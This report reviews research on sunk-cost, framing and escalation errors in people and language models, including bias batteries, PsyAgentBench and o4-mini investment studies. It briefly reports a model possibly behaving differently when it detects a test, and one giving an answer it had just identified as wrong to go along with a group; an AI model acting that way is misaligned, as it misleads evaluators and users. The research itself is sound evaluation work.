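# Sunk-Cost, Framing and Escalation Errors in Language Model Agents

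## Sunk cost, framing and escalation as decision errors

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot get back. Economists teach that choices should depend only on future costs and benefits, so letting a sunk cost influence them is called the *sunk-cost error*. People make this error when they sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket, or keep funding a failing project because most of the budget has gone. Psychologists study it alongside two related patterns. *Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a failing course of action, especially one that the decision-maker chose. A *framing effect* is a change in choice caused by wording alone, when the outcomes and their probabilities stay the same.

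Researchers now look for these errors in language models, the AI systems that produce text in reply to text. The simplest test is a *vignette*, a short written scenario ending in a question, which the model answers once, without consequences. But language models also work as *agents*, which take a series of actions, such as tool calls (commands to other software), bids or purchases, and receive the result of each. A coding agent, for instance, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again. An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its actions and the results it received in one run.

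A vignette elicits a model's *stated answer* about what is right or what it would do. A trajectory shows its *revealed behaviour*, meaning what it does when its choices have effects inside the task. The two can differ, just as a person can know the sunk-cost rule and still sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket.

### The forward-looking rule

The standard rule is to continue a project only if its expected future benefit exceeds its future cost. The expected benefit is the payoff multiplied by the chance of getting it.

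Suppose a company has spent 80 on a project. Finishing it will take another 30, and success would pay 100. If the chance of success is 20%, the expected benefit of finishing is 20, which is less than 30, so the company should stop. If the chance is 40%, the expected benefit is 40, so it should continue. The break-even chance is 30%. The company's final balance is -80 if it stops, -10 if it continues and succeeds, and -110 if it continues and fails. All three balances include the 80 already spent, so that amount doesn't affect which choice is better.

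| Already spent | Chance of success | Final balance if the company stops | Expected final balance if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20% | −80 | −90 |
| 80 | 40% | −80 | −70 |
| 0 | 20% | 0 | −10 |
| 0 | 40% | 0 | +10 |

Past spending lowers both balances in a row by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gap between them. Whatever the company spent before, continuing is worse than stopping by 10 at a 20% chance and better by 10 at a 40% chance. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is Sunk Cost Fallacy a Fallacy?* describes the sunk-cost error as treating resources already spent as though they were a future cost of quitting. At a 20% chance, that means comparing a "loss" of 80 from stopping with an expected loss of 10 from continuing, which makes continuing look better.

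Sunk costs can also lead a manager to abandon a project that is worth finishing. In this example, the company will have paid 110 to earn 100, so it ends up 10 down overall even if success is certain. A manager who refuses to finish for that reason is also counting the 80 already spent. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) gives an example from the 1880s, when Thomas Edison's lamp factory was running below capacity. Edison proposed to run it at full capacity and sell the extra lamps for less than their full cost of production, which his associates thought a very poor idea. But the factory had to pay its fixed costs either way. The change raised output by 25% and costs by 2%, and Edison sold the surplus in Europe for far more than it had added to his costs.

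The rule in this form assumes that the decision-maker cares only about the average result and has one choice left to make. If the agent can choose again after each step whether to stop, the formula is longer. In both cases, it is fair to judge the agent against a *reference policy*, the best available decision rule given only the information the agent had. By this standard, continuing a project with a 40% chance of success is not an error just because the project later fails.

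### Tickets, planes and dinners

Most of Arkes and Blumer's ten experiments put a written question to college students in Ohio and Oregon. The one with the largest effect asks the reader to imagine being president of an airline company that has put $10 million into building a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, another firm starts selling a plane that also evades radar and is much faster and far more economical. Asked whether the company should spend the last 10% of the money, 41 of 48 students said yes. A second group read a version in which the company had not started, and an employee proposed spending the last $1 million of research funds on such a plane. In that group, 10 of 60 said yes.

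That is a very large difference (85% against 17%), but it is unclear how much of it comes from past spending. Arkes and Blumer noticed that a $1 million plane might sound cheap and inferior next to a $10 million one, so they reran the second version with $10 million as the price, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But this change made the remaining costs unequal, since finishing the plane costs $1 million in the first version and starting it costs $10 million in the rerun. No version offers a $10 million plane for $1 million with nothing yet spent, and it is hard to see how one could, because the earlier spending is what makes the plane nearly finished. The story also gives no figure for what a finished plane would earn, so nobody can compute the right answer. Students who read about a project under way rated its chance of financial success higher, at 41 on a scale of 100, against 34 among those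 who read about a fresh proposal. Arkes and Blumer conceded that their more complex stories left room for other explanations.

Arkes and Blumer thought the ski-trip question was a purer test of sunk cost. The reader has bought a $100 ticket for a weekend in Michigan and a $50 ticket for a weekend in Wisconsin, expects to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then finds that both are for the same weekend. Neither ticket can be returned. The forward-looking choice is Wisconsin, yet 33 students picked Michigan and 28 picked Wisconsin. A later experiment in the series casts some doubt on whether the question isolates sunk cost. In that version, the reader has won a free trip and paid for neither, and the trips are only described as worth $100 and $50. Michigan still drew 44 of 86 students, about the same share. Arkes and Blumer ran this version to test whether having one's own money at stake strengthens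 the effect, and drew no firm conclusion. Many students may have taken a higher price as a sign of a better trip, even though they were told they would enjoy Wisconsin more, in which case the original question measured something besides sunk cost.

The field experiment measured real behaviour. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned the first 60 people who bought season tickets at the Ohio University Theater's ticket window to pay the normal price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. They dropped six people who had bought as couples, then collected the colour-coded stubs at each play. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. This is evidence that past payment changes what people do and that the effect fades, but the evidence is weaker than the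 experiment's fame suggests. Each group had fewer than 20 people, the first-half differences are significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, and the overall analysis found no significant effect of price.

Arkes and Blumer argue that people honour sunk costs because they dislike appearing wasteful. In their cleanest test of this, students imagined that they had cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and one at the full price of $5, and had to throw one away. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. The dinners differ only in past price, and the bias does no harm here because the meal is the same either way.

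Teaching students about sunk cost did not help them avoid the error. Of 61 students in an economics course, 20 still chose the Michigan ski trip, although their lectures and textbook had covered sunk cost that term. About a third of psychology students also chose it, whether or not they had ever taken economics.

### Responsibility for a failing investment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, shifted attention from the money already spent to whether the decision-maker was responsible for spending it. His participants, business students, played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) describe the task in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, where they adapt it for a language model. The executive first read ten years of financial data and gave $10 million of research funding to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products.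 The executive then saw results for the following five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, and split another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion. Participants in the low-responsibility condition made only the second decision, after inheriting the first from a predecessor. Those in the high-responsibility condition made both decisions and wrote their names on every page of the case materials to reinforce their sense of responsibility.

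People who had chosen the original division themselves and then seen it fail made the largest second investments in it. Past spending cannot explain this, because the first $10 million had been spent in every condition. The usual explanation is self-justification, since cutting off the division would mean admitting that their own choice was bad. But people who picked Consumer Products presumably thought it was the better division to begin with, and they may still have thought so after a few bad years. People who inherited the choice had never formed that view.

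The finding has also replicated poorly. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the task with 365 people and found no escalation; participants put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study whose researchers fixed their plan in advance, found partial support. So if a language model doesn't escalate on Staw's task, we can't safely conclude that it is more rational than people, because people today may not escalate on it either.

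### One outbreak in two wordings

The standard question in framing research comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined a disease expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programs. In the first wording, Program A saves 200 people, while Program B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose Program A, the certain option. A separate group of 155 read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people die, while Program D has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. In this group, 78% chose Program D, the gamble.

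Saving 200 out of 600 people is the same outcome as losing 400, so A matches C and B matches D. (This assumes that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean exactly 200, with the rest dying, which is unstated.) All four programmes save 200 people on average, so no single choice is wrong. The inconsistency appears only when the two groups' answers are compared.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people judge risky options. People rate outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and wording affects their choices by moving that point. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so people tend to prefer a sure gain to a gamble for more, and to prefer a gamble that might avoid a loss to accepting a sure one.

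Some framing errors cost money. In another of their problems, students made two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most students (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better either way. When a different group saw the combined outcomes, all 86 chose the better pair. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern of choices.

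### Telling the errors apart

Prospect theory also ties framing to sunk cost. Tversky and Kahneman describe a gambler who is $140 down at the races and is considering a $10 bet at 15 to 1 on the last race. Measured from the present, the bet might win him $140 or lose him $10. Measured from the start of the day, it might bring him back to even or leave him $150 down, and the theory predicts that he will be more willing to take risks in that frame. Arkes and Blumer applied the same reasoning to the owner of a half-built plane.

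The errors still need different tests, as the project from the worked example shows. In each test, the remaining cost stays at 30, the payoff at 100 and the chance of success at 20%. If a decision-maker stops when 8 has been spent but continues when 80 has, that is a sunk-cost error. If the decision changes when "your predecessor approved this project" changes to "you approved this project", responsibility is affecting the decision, and that is escalation of commitment. If it changes when "a 20% chance of success" becomes "an 80% chance of failure", that is framing. Each comparison needs a *matched control*, a condition identical to the test condition except for the one feature under study. The radar-plane story lacked a fully matched control.

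An agent can also carry on too long for other reasons, such as misjudging the odds or following an instruction never to give up. *Over-persistence* means continuing, for any reason, after the available evidence shows that stopping or switching is better. Its opposite, *premature stopping*, means giving up or settling while continuing is still the better choice. Software companies also use "escalation" for passing a blocked task to a human, which this report calls *handoff*.

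### When persisting is reasonable

Several writers think people are too quick to call sunk-cost behaviour irrational. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is rational in a broad range of situations to let sunk costs affect behaviour, because they carry information, reputation matters, and money and time are limited. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern goes further in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, arguing that many supposed cases in people and animals are not errors, and that the bias may help individuals by encouraging them to learn. On this view, the convincing examples come mostly from organisations, where competition and other non-psychological causes probably drive them. Arkes and Blumer similarly allowed that two US senators who defended the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee waterway in 1981 by citing the money already invested may have had other motives.

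The worked example can include most of these reasons. In the 20% case, continuing loses 10 on average, so a cancellation fee of 15 would make continuing the cheaper option. Damage to reputation counts in the same way, because if customers will trust the company less after it abandons a project, that is a future loss. Retained progress is already counted, because it reduces the cost of finishing from 110 to 30. Budget limits matter because the money left restricts the company's options. A company that began with 110 and has spent 80 can afford to finish this project but cannot start another of the same size, however promising.

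Learning from past effort is a subtler consideration because it can raise or lower the estimated odds of success. Someone who knows that a key is in one of ten boxes, and has opened eight empty ones, has an even chance of finding it in the next. But eight failed fixes for a software fault mainly show that the fault is hard, if there is no assurance that a ninth will be any different. Continuing can also produce information that is useful elsewhere, even when the project itself looks poor. Arkes and Blumer report a similar objection from other researchers in discussing the wait for a late bus: waiting longer does bring the bus closer, so patience may be sensible.

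All of these reasons are consistent with the rule. Fees, reputation, remaining work, remaining budget and revised odds change what can be expected from continuing or stopping, and none of them makes the 80 itself a reason to go on. But an experiment that ignores these reasons can mistake sound persistence for a sunk-cost error. In ordinary life, projects with more behind them usually have less left to do, and abandoning them usually does more harm, so a person or an agent that persists more after heavy spending may be responding to exactly the right things. The LessWrong commenter makes the same distinction, saying that whether the reasoning is fallacious is a simple question but whether humans are prone to it is not.

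Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, defend attention to sunk costs when memory is imperfect. A person who no longer recalls why a project seemed worth starting can treat a large past outlay as a sign that the reasons were good. In their experiment, participants with limited memory became more eager to finish when the earlier cost was high, while participants without that limit leaned the other way. Past cost is useful evidence about the future only to someone who has lost better evidence, so an agent that can still read its whole trajectory has little use for it. It might be of some use to an agent working from a shortened record.

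The other defence comes from Shlomi Sher, Johannes Müller-Trede and Craig McKenzie, and is summarised in IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025). They argue that people who have no settled preference between two options may reasonably stick with the one they first picked, for consistency and stability. The article's examples, which include John le Carré's first two modest-selling novels and Apple's failed Lisa computer, are weak support because everyone now knows that these ventures led to later success. The argument is stronger than the examples, but it applies only when the person cannot rank the options. It does not justify spending 30 on a 20% chance of 100, because both sides of that choice are sums of money.

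## What models answer on written scenarios

Written scenarios are the cheapest way to look for decision errors in a language model. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran 30,000 tests on each of 20 models for a total of $793.55 in model fees. Large sets of tests like this, which psychologists call *batteries*, have produced many inconsistent figures on framing in language models, and most of them don't measure sunk cost.

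### How a battery works

Tests usually pair a treatment prompt, which contains the feature under study, with a matched control. In most batteries, the model answers the two prompts in separate conversations, so it can't identify them as a pair.

| Error | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Finishing a project will cost $30 million, with a 20% chance of earning $100 million. Do you continue or stop? | Your company has already spent $80 million on a project. Finishing it will cost $30 million, with a 20% chance of earning $100 million. Do you continue or stop? |
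| Framing | You receive $1,000. Now choose between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a sure gain of $500. | You receive $2,000. Now choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. |

The sunk-cost pair reuses the project from the worked example, where stopping is right in both versions. The framing pair condenses two questions from Kahneman and Tversky (1979), which Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) later put to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. In both versions, the sure option leaves the player with $1,500 and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the control and the gamble in the treatment.

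When the answer is a choice between two options, researchers run each version many times and subtract one rate from the other. A model that continues the project in 40% of treatment runs and 5% of control runs has a sunk-cost effect of 0.35. Ratings need a different formula. Malberg and colleagues ask for an answer on a 7-point or 11-point scale and, for most biases, compute:

score = k × (control answer − treatment answer) ÷ (the larger of the two answers)

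Here k is +1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a shift in the direction that people show. If a model rates a proposal at 5 under positive wording and 3 under negative wording, the score is 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The formula makes harsh raters look more biased than generous ones, because a two-point drop scores 0.67 if it runs from 3 to 1 but only 0.29 if it runs from 7 to 5.

Malberg and colleagues wrote a pair of templates for each of 30 biases. GPT-4o then filled the gaps in each pair to fit 200 management scenarios, five times per scenario, which produced 30,000 tests. The researchers checked 300 of these themselves and found flaws in three. They also reversed the order of the options in half the tests, because models tend to favour answers in certain positions.

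### Three different tests called framing

In Malberg and colleagues' framing test, the model rates something based on one performance figure, stated either positively (say, 80% of deliveries arrived on time) or negatively (20% arrived late). The average score across the 20 models was 0.41, which tied framing with two other biases for second place among the 30. GPT-4o scored 0.48. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 0.10, but it failed to pick an option in a third of all its tests, so its low score isn't evidence of good judgment.

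In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 100 pairs of these items for each bias and counted how often the treatment answer matched the control answer. For framing, the two matched only 17.7% of the time, rising to 24.3% when the prompt told the models to think carefully and use only objective facts. A match rate ignores how far the answer moved, so this result may well describe the same behaviour as the average score of 0.41, even though it sounds much worse.

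*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger battery and a different sense of "framing". It reports 2,887,500 responses from 45 models, across eight biases and five levels of prompt detail. Its example of a framing item offers two surgeons, one with an 11% mortality rate and the other with an 83% success rate. A model that picks the second surgeon counts as biased, because the first has an 89% success rate. The wording makes the better option harder to recognize, whereas the usual definition of framing requires both options to be the same outcome in different words.

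Knipper and colleagues also score single answers rather than pairs. Their resistance score is the share of all responses that do not show the bias, so an irrelevant answer counts as resistance. On framing, scores ranged from 0.13 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 0.94 for o4-mini, with GPT-4.1 at 0.81 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.75. There is no control in which both surgeons have success rates, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from the word "mortality" and how much from weak arithmetic. Arithmetic probably explains some of it, because QwQ-32B, trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.82, while Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without that training, scored 0.60. Average resistance to framing was slightly higher when prompts had more detail, at 0.47 with the barest prompts and between 0.51 and 0.56 with fuller ones.

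Bini and colleagues' gamble question, which they ran 100 times on each model, is closest to the classic experiments. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the human pattern all 100 times, and Llama 3 70B took the sure option in both versions all 100 times. This is a strong result because both versions were in the same prompt and the models could have compared them, although an instruction told them to treat each scenario as completely separate. Bini and colleagues classify the sure option in both versions as "rational" and the gamble in both as "other", but a player who likes risk could consistently take the gamble without making a framing error.

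The batteries also seem to give conflicting results on model size. Knipper and colleagues found that larger models resisted bias better, with most of the gain coming below 32 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Bini and colleagues found that large models were 33 percentage points less likely than smaller models from the same families to give the "rational" answer to the six preference questions, which include the gamble pair.

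The questions explain much of this. The surgeon question has a right answer, which a model can find by subtracting 11 from 100. The gamble question, like the disease outbreak question, has no right answer, because both gamble options are worth $1,500 on average. Being better at calculation therefore helps with the surgeon question but does little for the gamble question. Bini and colleagues' other ten questions fit this explanation. They concern probability and evidence and have right answers, and the large models were 24 points *more* likely to answer them rationally. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback also pulls large models towards human preferences, but they did not test that.

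These models are also old. The newest models Knipper and colleagues tested date from the spring of 2025, and Bini and colleagues chose theirs from the models of 2022 to 2024. So the scores are better evidence about how the tests work than about the models companies now deploy as agents.

### The missing sunk-cost test

None of these four batteries reports a result for sunk cost. Malberg and colleagues test for escalation of commitment, but they vary who was responsible for the past decision, not how much has been spent. The model reads about a decision that either it or someone else made, and about the evidence against that decision, then rates how likely it is to change course. GPT-4o scored 0.12, and escalation of commitment ranked 21st of the 30 biases by average score.

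The test in the battery that comes closest to sunk cost is for *mental accounting*, the habit of treating money differently according to its intended purpose. Malberg and colleagues based it on a question in which a theatregoer loses either a ticket or the same amount in cash, and must decide whether to pay for a ticket. In their version, a manager has lost either an investment or an unrelated sum of equal size, and must decide whether to invest. Neither loss can be recovered, so which one occurred should not affect the decision. GPT-4o scored 0.74, so the past loss, or at least its label, did influence the model's answers. But the test can't show whether a larger past loss would have had more influence than a smaller one, which is the question for sunk cost.

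This gap has already caused a mistake in the literature. Huang and colleagues credit Malberg and colleagues with finding that models recommend continuing failing projects when a prompt mentions sunk costs, but Malberg's escalation test does not vary whether the prompt mentions them. *CogBias* itself lists sunk cost among the categories its judgment items cover but gives no separate figure for it.

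### Models that have read the experiments

A language model's training text probably includes the radar-blank plane and the ski trip, along with the percentages and several decades of commentary, whereas a student in 1985 had probably never heard of either scenario. Bose (2026) explains in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* why this makes a replication hard to interpret. A model that gives the human answer to a classic question may have the same weakness as people, but it may instead have recognised the experiment and produced the behaviour that subjects are supposed to show, or be repeating memorised figures.

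Most people learn about sunk cost from text that warns against it as a fallacy. A model may also avoid the error on anything that looks like a sunk-cost question simply because its training data repeats that warning so often.

Bini and colleagues found a related effect while trying to reduce the errors. They gave models a summary of prospect theory, including the mistakes people make, and told them to avoid those mistakes. On the three questions drawn from prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute this to information overload. That may be part of the cause, but a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility also added a lot of text, and it failed to help without making the answers worse. It seems at least as likely that describing how people choose prompted the models to choose the same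 way.

### PsyAgentBench

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, runs each experiment in twelve conditions to try to separate these explanations. Half the prompts name the experiment, for example by telling the model that it is taking part in a study of anchoring bias, and half present the same task as routine work. Half use the textbook content, and half use invented content with the same structure, such as a fictional logistics failure in place of Tversky and Kahneman's disease outbreak. The prompt also gives the model no personality, a warm and cooperative one, or a sceptical one that is comfortable disagreeing.

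Bose ran 8 to 12 items per condition with 20 random seeds. All the framing and sunk-cost trials used one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The framing effect is the share of trials in which the model chooses the sure option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. The sunk-cost effect is the rate at which the model chooses to continue when the scenario includes a sentence about prior investment minus the rate when it doesn't.

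| Content | Experiment named? | Personality | Framing effect | Sunk-cost effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | No | None | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Textbook | No | Agreeable | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| Textbook | No | Sceptical | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Textbook | Yes | None | 0.619 | 0.000 |
| Textbook | Yes | Agreeable | 0.562 | 0.000 |
| Textbook | Yes | Sceptical | −0.319 | 0.006 |
| Invented | No | None | 0.019 | 0.000 |
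| Invented | No | Agreeable | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Invented | No | Sceptical | −0.144 | −0.013 |
| Invented | Yes | None | 0.787 | 0.000 |
| Invented | Yes | Agreeable | 0.537 | 0.000 |
| Invented | Yes | Sceptical | −0.456 | −0.019 |
| *People, from earlier studies* | | | *about 0.50* | *about 0.35* |

When the prompt assigns no personality, framing has little effect until the prompt names the experiment, and then the effect is larger than in humans. Memorised percentages can't explain this. On the textbook outbreak problem, the model chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording, compared with 72% and 22% for Tversky and Kahneman's students. The effect was also larger on invented content, where the model had no published figures to repeat. Bose suggests that the model may have learned a general script for framing experiments and follows it when the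 prompt names one. The model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, and these data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Some of the framing findings are less secure. The increase on invented content disappears under the agreeable personality, where the effect is slightly smaller than on the textbook version. Bose used only one textbook scenario and one invented one, and treats the difference as suggestive. With no personality, the model nearly always took the sure option under both wordings, which left little room for a mild framing effect to appear. The sceptical personality offers a partial check, because it brought both rates down to around 50% and the effect on the textbook scenario was still only 0.037.

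Language models can show framing effects even when the prompt doesn't name the experiment. Malberg and colleagues' prompts never named the bias and still produced an average score of 0.41. Three of Bini and colleagues' models showed the human pattern without any label, although they may have recognised a famous question. PsyAgentBench does show, however, that a few words about the purpose of a test can move a model from almost no framing effect to a larger one than people show.

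The benchmark's conformity experiment is the clearest case of a model acting out a part. In Solomon Asch's original, a participant hears several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. On the textbook version, gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment and never when it didn't. In some of the conforming replies, the model stated the correct length before going along with the group. Two Llama models conformed close to 0% of the time whether or not the prompt named the experiment. But when the prompt named it and also supplied the agreeable personality, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46.2% of the time on the textbook lines and 3.8% on invented symbols, which looks a lot like recall.

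Anchoring is the pull of a first number on a later estimate. The anchor had no effect on general-knowledge questions, but the model more or less repeated it when estimating invented quantities. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so using it may have been sensible. In a fifth experiment, on favouritism between arbitrary groups, the model refused to divide the points in as many as 23.8% of trials, and the refusals were so uneven across conditions that Bose treats them as the main finding. Two further experiments failed as tests. In one, on returning favours, the agreeable personality always complied and the sceptical one almost never did, whatever the other party had done. Bose released 41,904 trials covering all seven experiments.

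### How far the sunk-cost result reaches

The sunk-cost column is the most uniform in the benchmark. Nine of the twelve values are exactly zero, and the other three are one, two and three responses out of 160. Bose notes that Pagliaro (2026), using a separate test battery, found weak to negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. However, Pagliaro also found that most bias scores depend heavily on the exact wording of the prompt.

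Bose offers one possible explanation, that loss aversion, pride and anticipated regret drive sunk-cost behaviour in people and have no counterpart in a text-based test. This can't fully explain the result, because the conformity experiment presumably put no social pressure on the model either, yet the model gave answers it had just identified as wrong once the experiment was named. It could have acted out the sunk-cost error in the same way. Perhaps it didn't because the term "sunk cost" is associated with advice about what not to do, whereas "framing experiment" is associated with descriptions of what people do. That is a guess, and a good way to start checking it would be the control Bose proposes for later work, which is to give the model the wrong experiment's name.

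A more basic concern is that the prompts made the right answer easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model may therefore have chosen to abandon it almost every time in both versions, which would have hidden a small effect of past spending.

In the worked example, suppose that a model treats the 80 already spent as adding 5 to the value of continuing. At a 20% chance of success, continuing seems to be worth 25, which is less than the remaining cost of 30, so the model stops and looks unbiased. At a 27% chance, continuing seems to be worth 32, and the model continues when it should stop. A test at 20% would miss this bias, along with any other weight on past spending smaller than 10. Detecting it requires a prompt that puts the project close to the break-even point and does not state the verdict.

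The comparison with people is also loose. The human figure of 0.35 summarises other studies with different wordings, and PsyAgentBench did not test its own prompts on people. People might also have scored low when given such plain advice. But the radar-plane story came close to giving that advice, and most of the students still voted to finish, so the zeros are still informative. On these prompts, a mention of money already spent did not lead gpt-oss-120B to ignore an explicit statement that stopping was better, and neither the experiment's name nor a change of personality altered that.

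An agent is rarely told its prospects. A coding agent forty steps into a failing repair has to judge from the error messages in its trajectory whether the approach can still work, estimate how much work remains, and compare that with starting again. Past effort could distort any of those judgments before the agent reaches the choice that the vignette tests. Something like this may have happened to Arkes and Blumer's students, who gave the plane already under construction better odds of financial success than the fresh proposal. Bose's prompts supply the prospects in advance, which leaves little room for this distortion. A model could therefore score zero in all twelve conditions and still persist too long when it has to estimate the odds itself.

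## Investment cases with responsibility, peers and pressure

Bose's prompts stated each project's prospects. Staw's investment task gives only financial figures, so the decision-maker has to judge the prospects, and the decision under study follows an earlier one. Barkett and colleagues ran four versions of this task, totaling 6,500 trials, on o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They report little escalation when the model decides alone, and a great deal when it decides with a peer or plays an executive under personal pressure. The evidence mostly supports the first finding, but support for the other two is much weaker.

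### The model as investor

The investor study follows Staw's design and has 2,000 runs. In half of them, o4-mini chose where to invest the first $10 million, and in the other half it inherited a predecessor's choice. The table shows how much of the second $20 million went, on average, to the division that received the first investment.

| Who made the first choice | After good results | After bad results |
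|---|---|---|
| The model | $14.41M | $4.65M |
| A predecessor | $14.19M | $5.18M |

Results account for 89% of the variation in the amounts the model gave, and responsibility accounts for 0.2%. After bad results, the model gave $0.53 million less to a division it had chosen itself than to one it had not chosen, whereas Staw's participants gave the most in that condition. The model never gave more than $8 million of the $20 million to a division it had chosen that then did badly.

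The $0.53 million gap is too consistent to be chance, but responsibility may not be the cause. When the model had made the first choice, the prompt also warned that senior management was watching closely and that the executive's job depended on sound judgment. The prompt about an inherited choice had no warning like this, and a threat of dismissal could make a model give less money to a losing division regardless of who had picked it. The mix of divisions may also differ between the two conditions, because o4-mini picked the first division in one and a random draw picked it in the other. So the study is good evidence that o4-mini did not escalate on this task, but weak evidence that it has the opposite bias.

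The right split is also unclear. As Barkett and colleagues describe them, the case materials report past performance but give no figure for what another million dollars of research would earn in either division. Without that figure there is no reference policy, so $4.65 million for the failing division could be too much or too little.

### The model as adviser

In the adviser study, also 2,000 runs, a vice-president has made the first investment alone and now asks o4-mini about a plan for the next $20 million. The plan is either to reinvest in the same division or to switch to the other one. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model gave its "support":

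| Results so far | Vice-president's plan | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0.0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues describe these figures as support for the vice-president's plan. That reading is odd because it would mean that o4-mini supported leaving a successful division and opposed leaving a failing one, the reverse of what it did as an investor. Barkett and colleagues also add the four rows and conclude that the model "supported escalation" in 26% of cases, or 520 runs. But in 429 of those runs the vice-president proposed leaving a *successful* division, so there was no failing course of action to escalate.

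All four rows would roughly fit a different definition, in which a run counts as support when the model recommends more money for the original division than the vice-president proposed. An adviser who follows the results would do that often when the plan is to leave a successful division, and much less often in the other three cases. This is a guess, as the paper doesn't define the score. On the first reading, the 0.0% means that o4-mini rejected every plan to reinvest in a failing division, whereas on the second it means only that o4-mini never recommended more than the vice-president proposed, and it could have approved the plan every time. The study therefore can't establish that o4-mini resists someone else's escalation.

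### Two models deciding together

In 500 runs, two models exchanged three rounds of messages before the second investment, after the first had gone badly. In 251 of these runs, the prompt described the models as peers who would decide jointly. Barkett and colleagues counted 249 of them (99.2%) as escalation, the highest rate in the paper. In the other 249 runs, a vice-president made the decision and an assistant could only advise, and 115 (46.2%) counted as escalation.

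Barkett and colleagues don't define escalation here either. They probably don't mean giving the failing division most of the money. When o4-mini worked alone, it never did that with its own failed choice, so under that definition, adding an assistant with no vote would have raised the escalation rate from zero to 46%. The paper doesn't discuss such a surprisingly large increase. If escalation means giving the failing division any money at all, most of the solo runs would count too.

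The reported numbers also conflict. The results table lists the average share of money for Consumer Products as 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, which are the same values as the escalation rates. It then gives an overall average of 0.487, but those two figures would average about 0.73. A share for Consumer Products also can't measure escalation unless that division received the first investment.

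More worryingly, Barkett and colleagues write of their statistical test that they would expect about 68 escalation cases in each condition if the hierarchy made no difference. They counted 364 escalations across the two conditions, so the expected number is about 182. The figure of 68 is right for the 136 runs that did *not* count as escalation.

This could be an error in one sentence, or the labels could be swapped throughout. If they are, the peers escalated in 2 of 251 runs (0.8%) and the hierarchies in 134 of 249 (53.8%), and the main finding reverses. The test statistic can't show which is true because it is the same either way. The discussion contradicts itself, listing this study among those that found rational behaviour and then, two paragraphs later, describing escalation among peers as near-universal. Swapped labels would make the peer results consistent with the solo runs, but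 they would make the hierarchy results even harder to explain. Barkett and colleagues link to their materials, so a recount should be possible. Until someone does one, the study supports only the claim that the two arrangements led to very different outcomes.

### A vice-president with stock options

In the pressure study, o4-mini plays a vice-president of finance who has championed Division A for over two decades. Division A has been declining while a competing division gains momentum. The vice-president has stock options tied to Division A, a job and reputation at risk, a divorce under way, and a child's college tuition to pay. The model divides $50 million between the two divisions. Over 2,000 runs, it gave Division A an average of 68.95% of the money, or about $34.5 million.

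Barkett and colleagues call this escalation, but much of it may be self-interest. Suppose that every $10 million of investment adds $8 million to the value of Division A or $15 million to the value of a rival division. The company should invest everything in the rival. But if the vice-president's options pay 1% of any gain in Division A and nothing for the rival, each $10 million earns the vice-president $80,000 if it goes to Division A and nothing if it goes to the rival. A selfish vice-president would fund Division A even if the company had never spent a dollar on it. This conflict of interest is serious for shareholders, but it can arise without any attachment to past spending or past choices.

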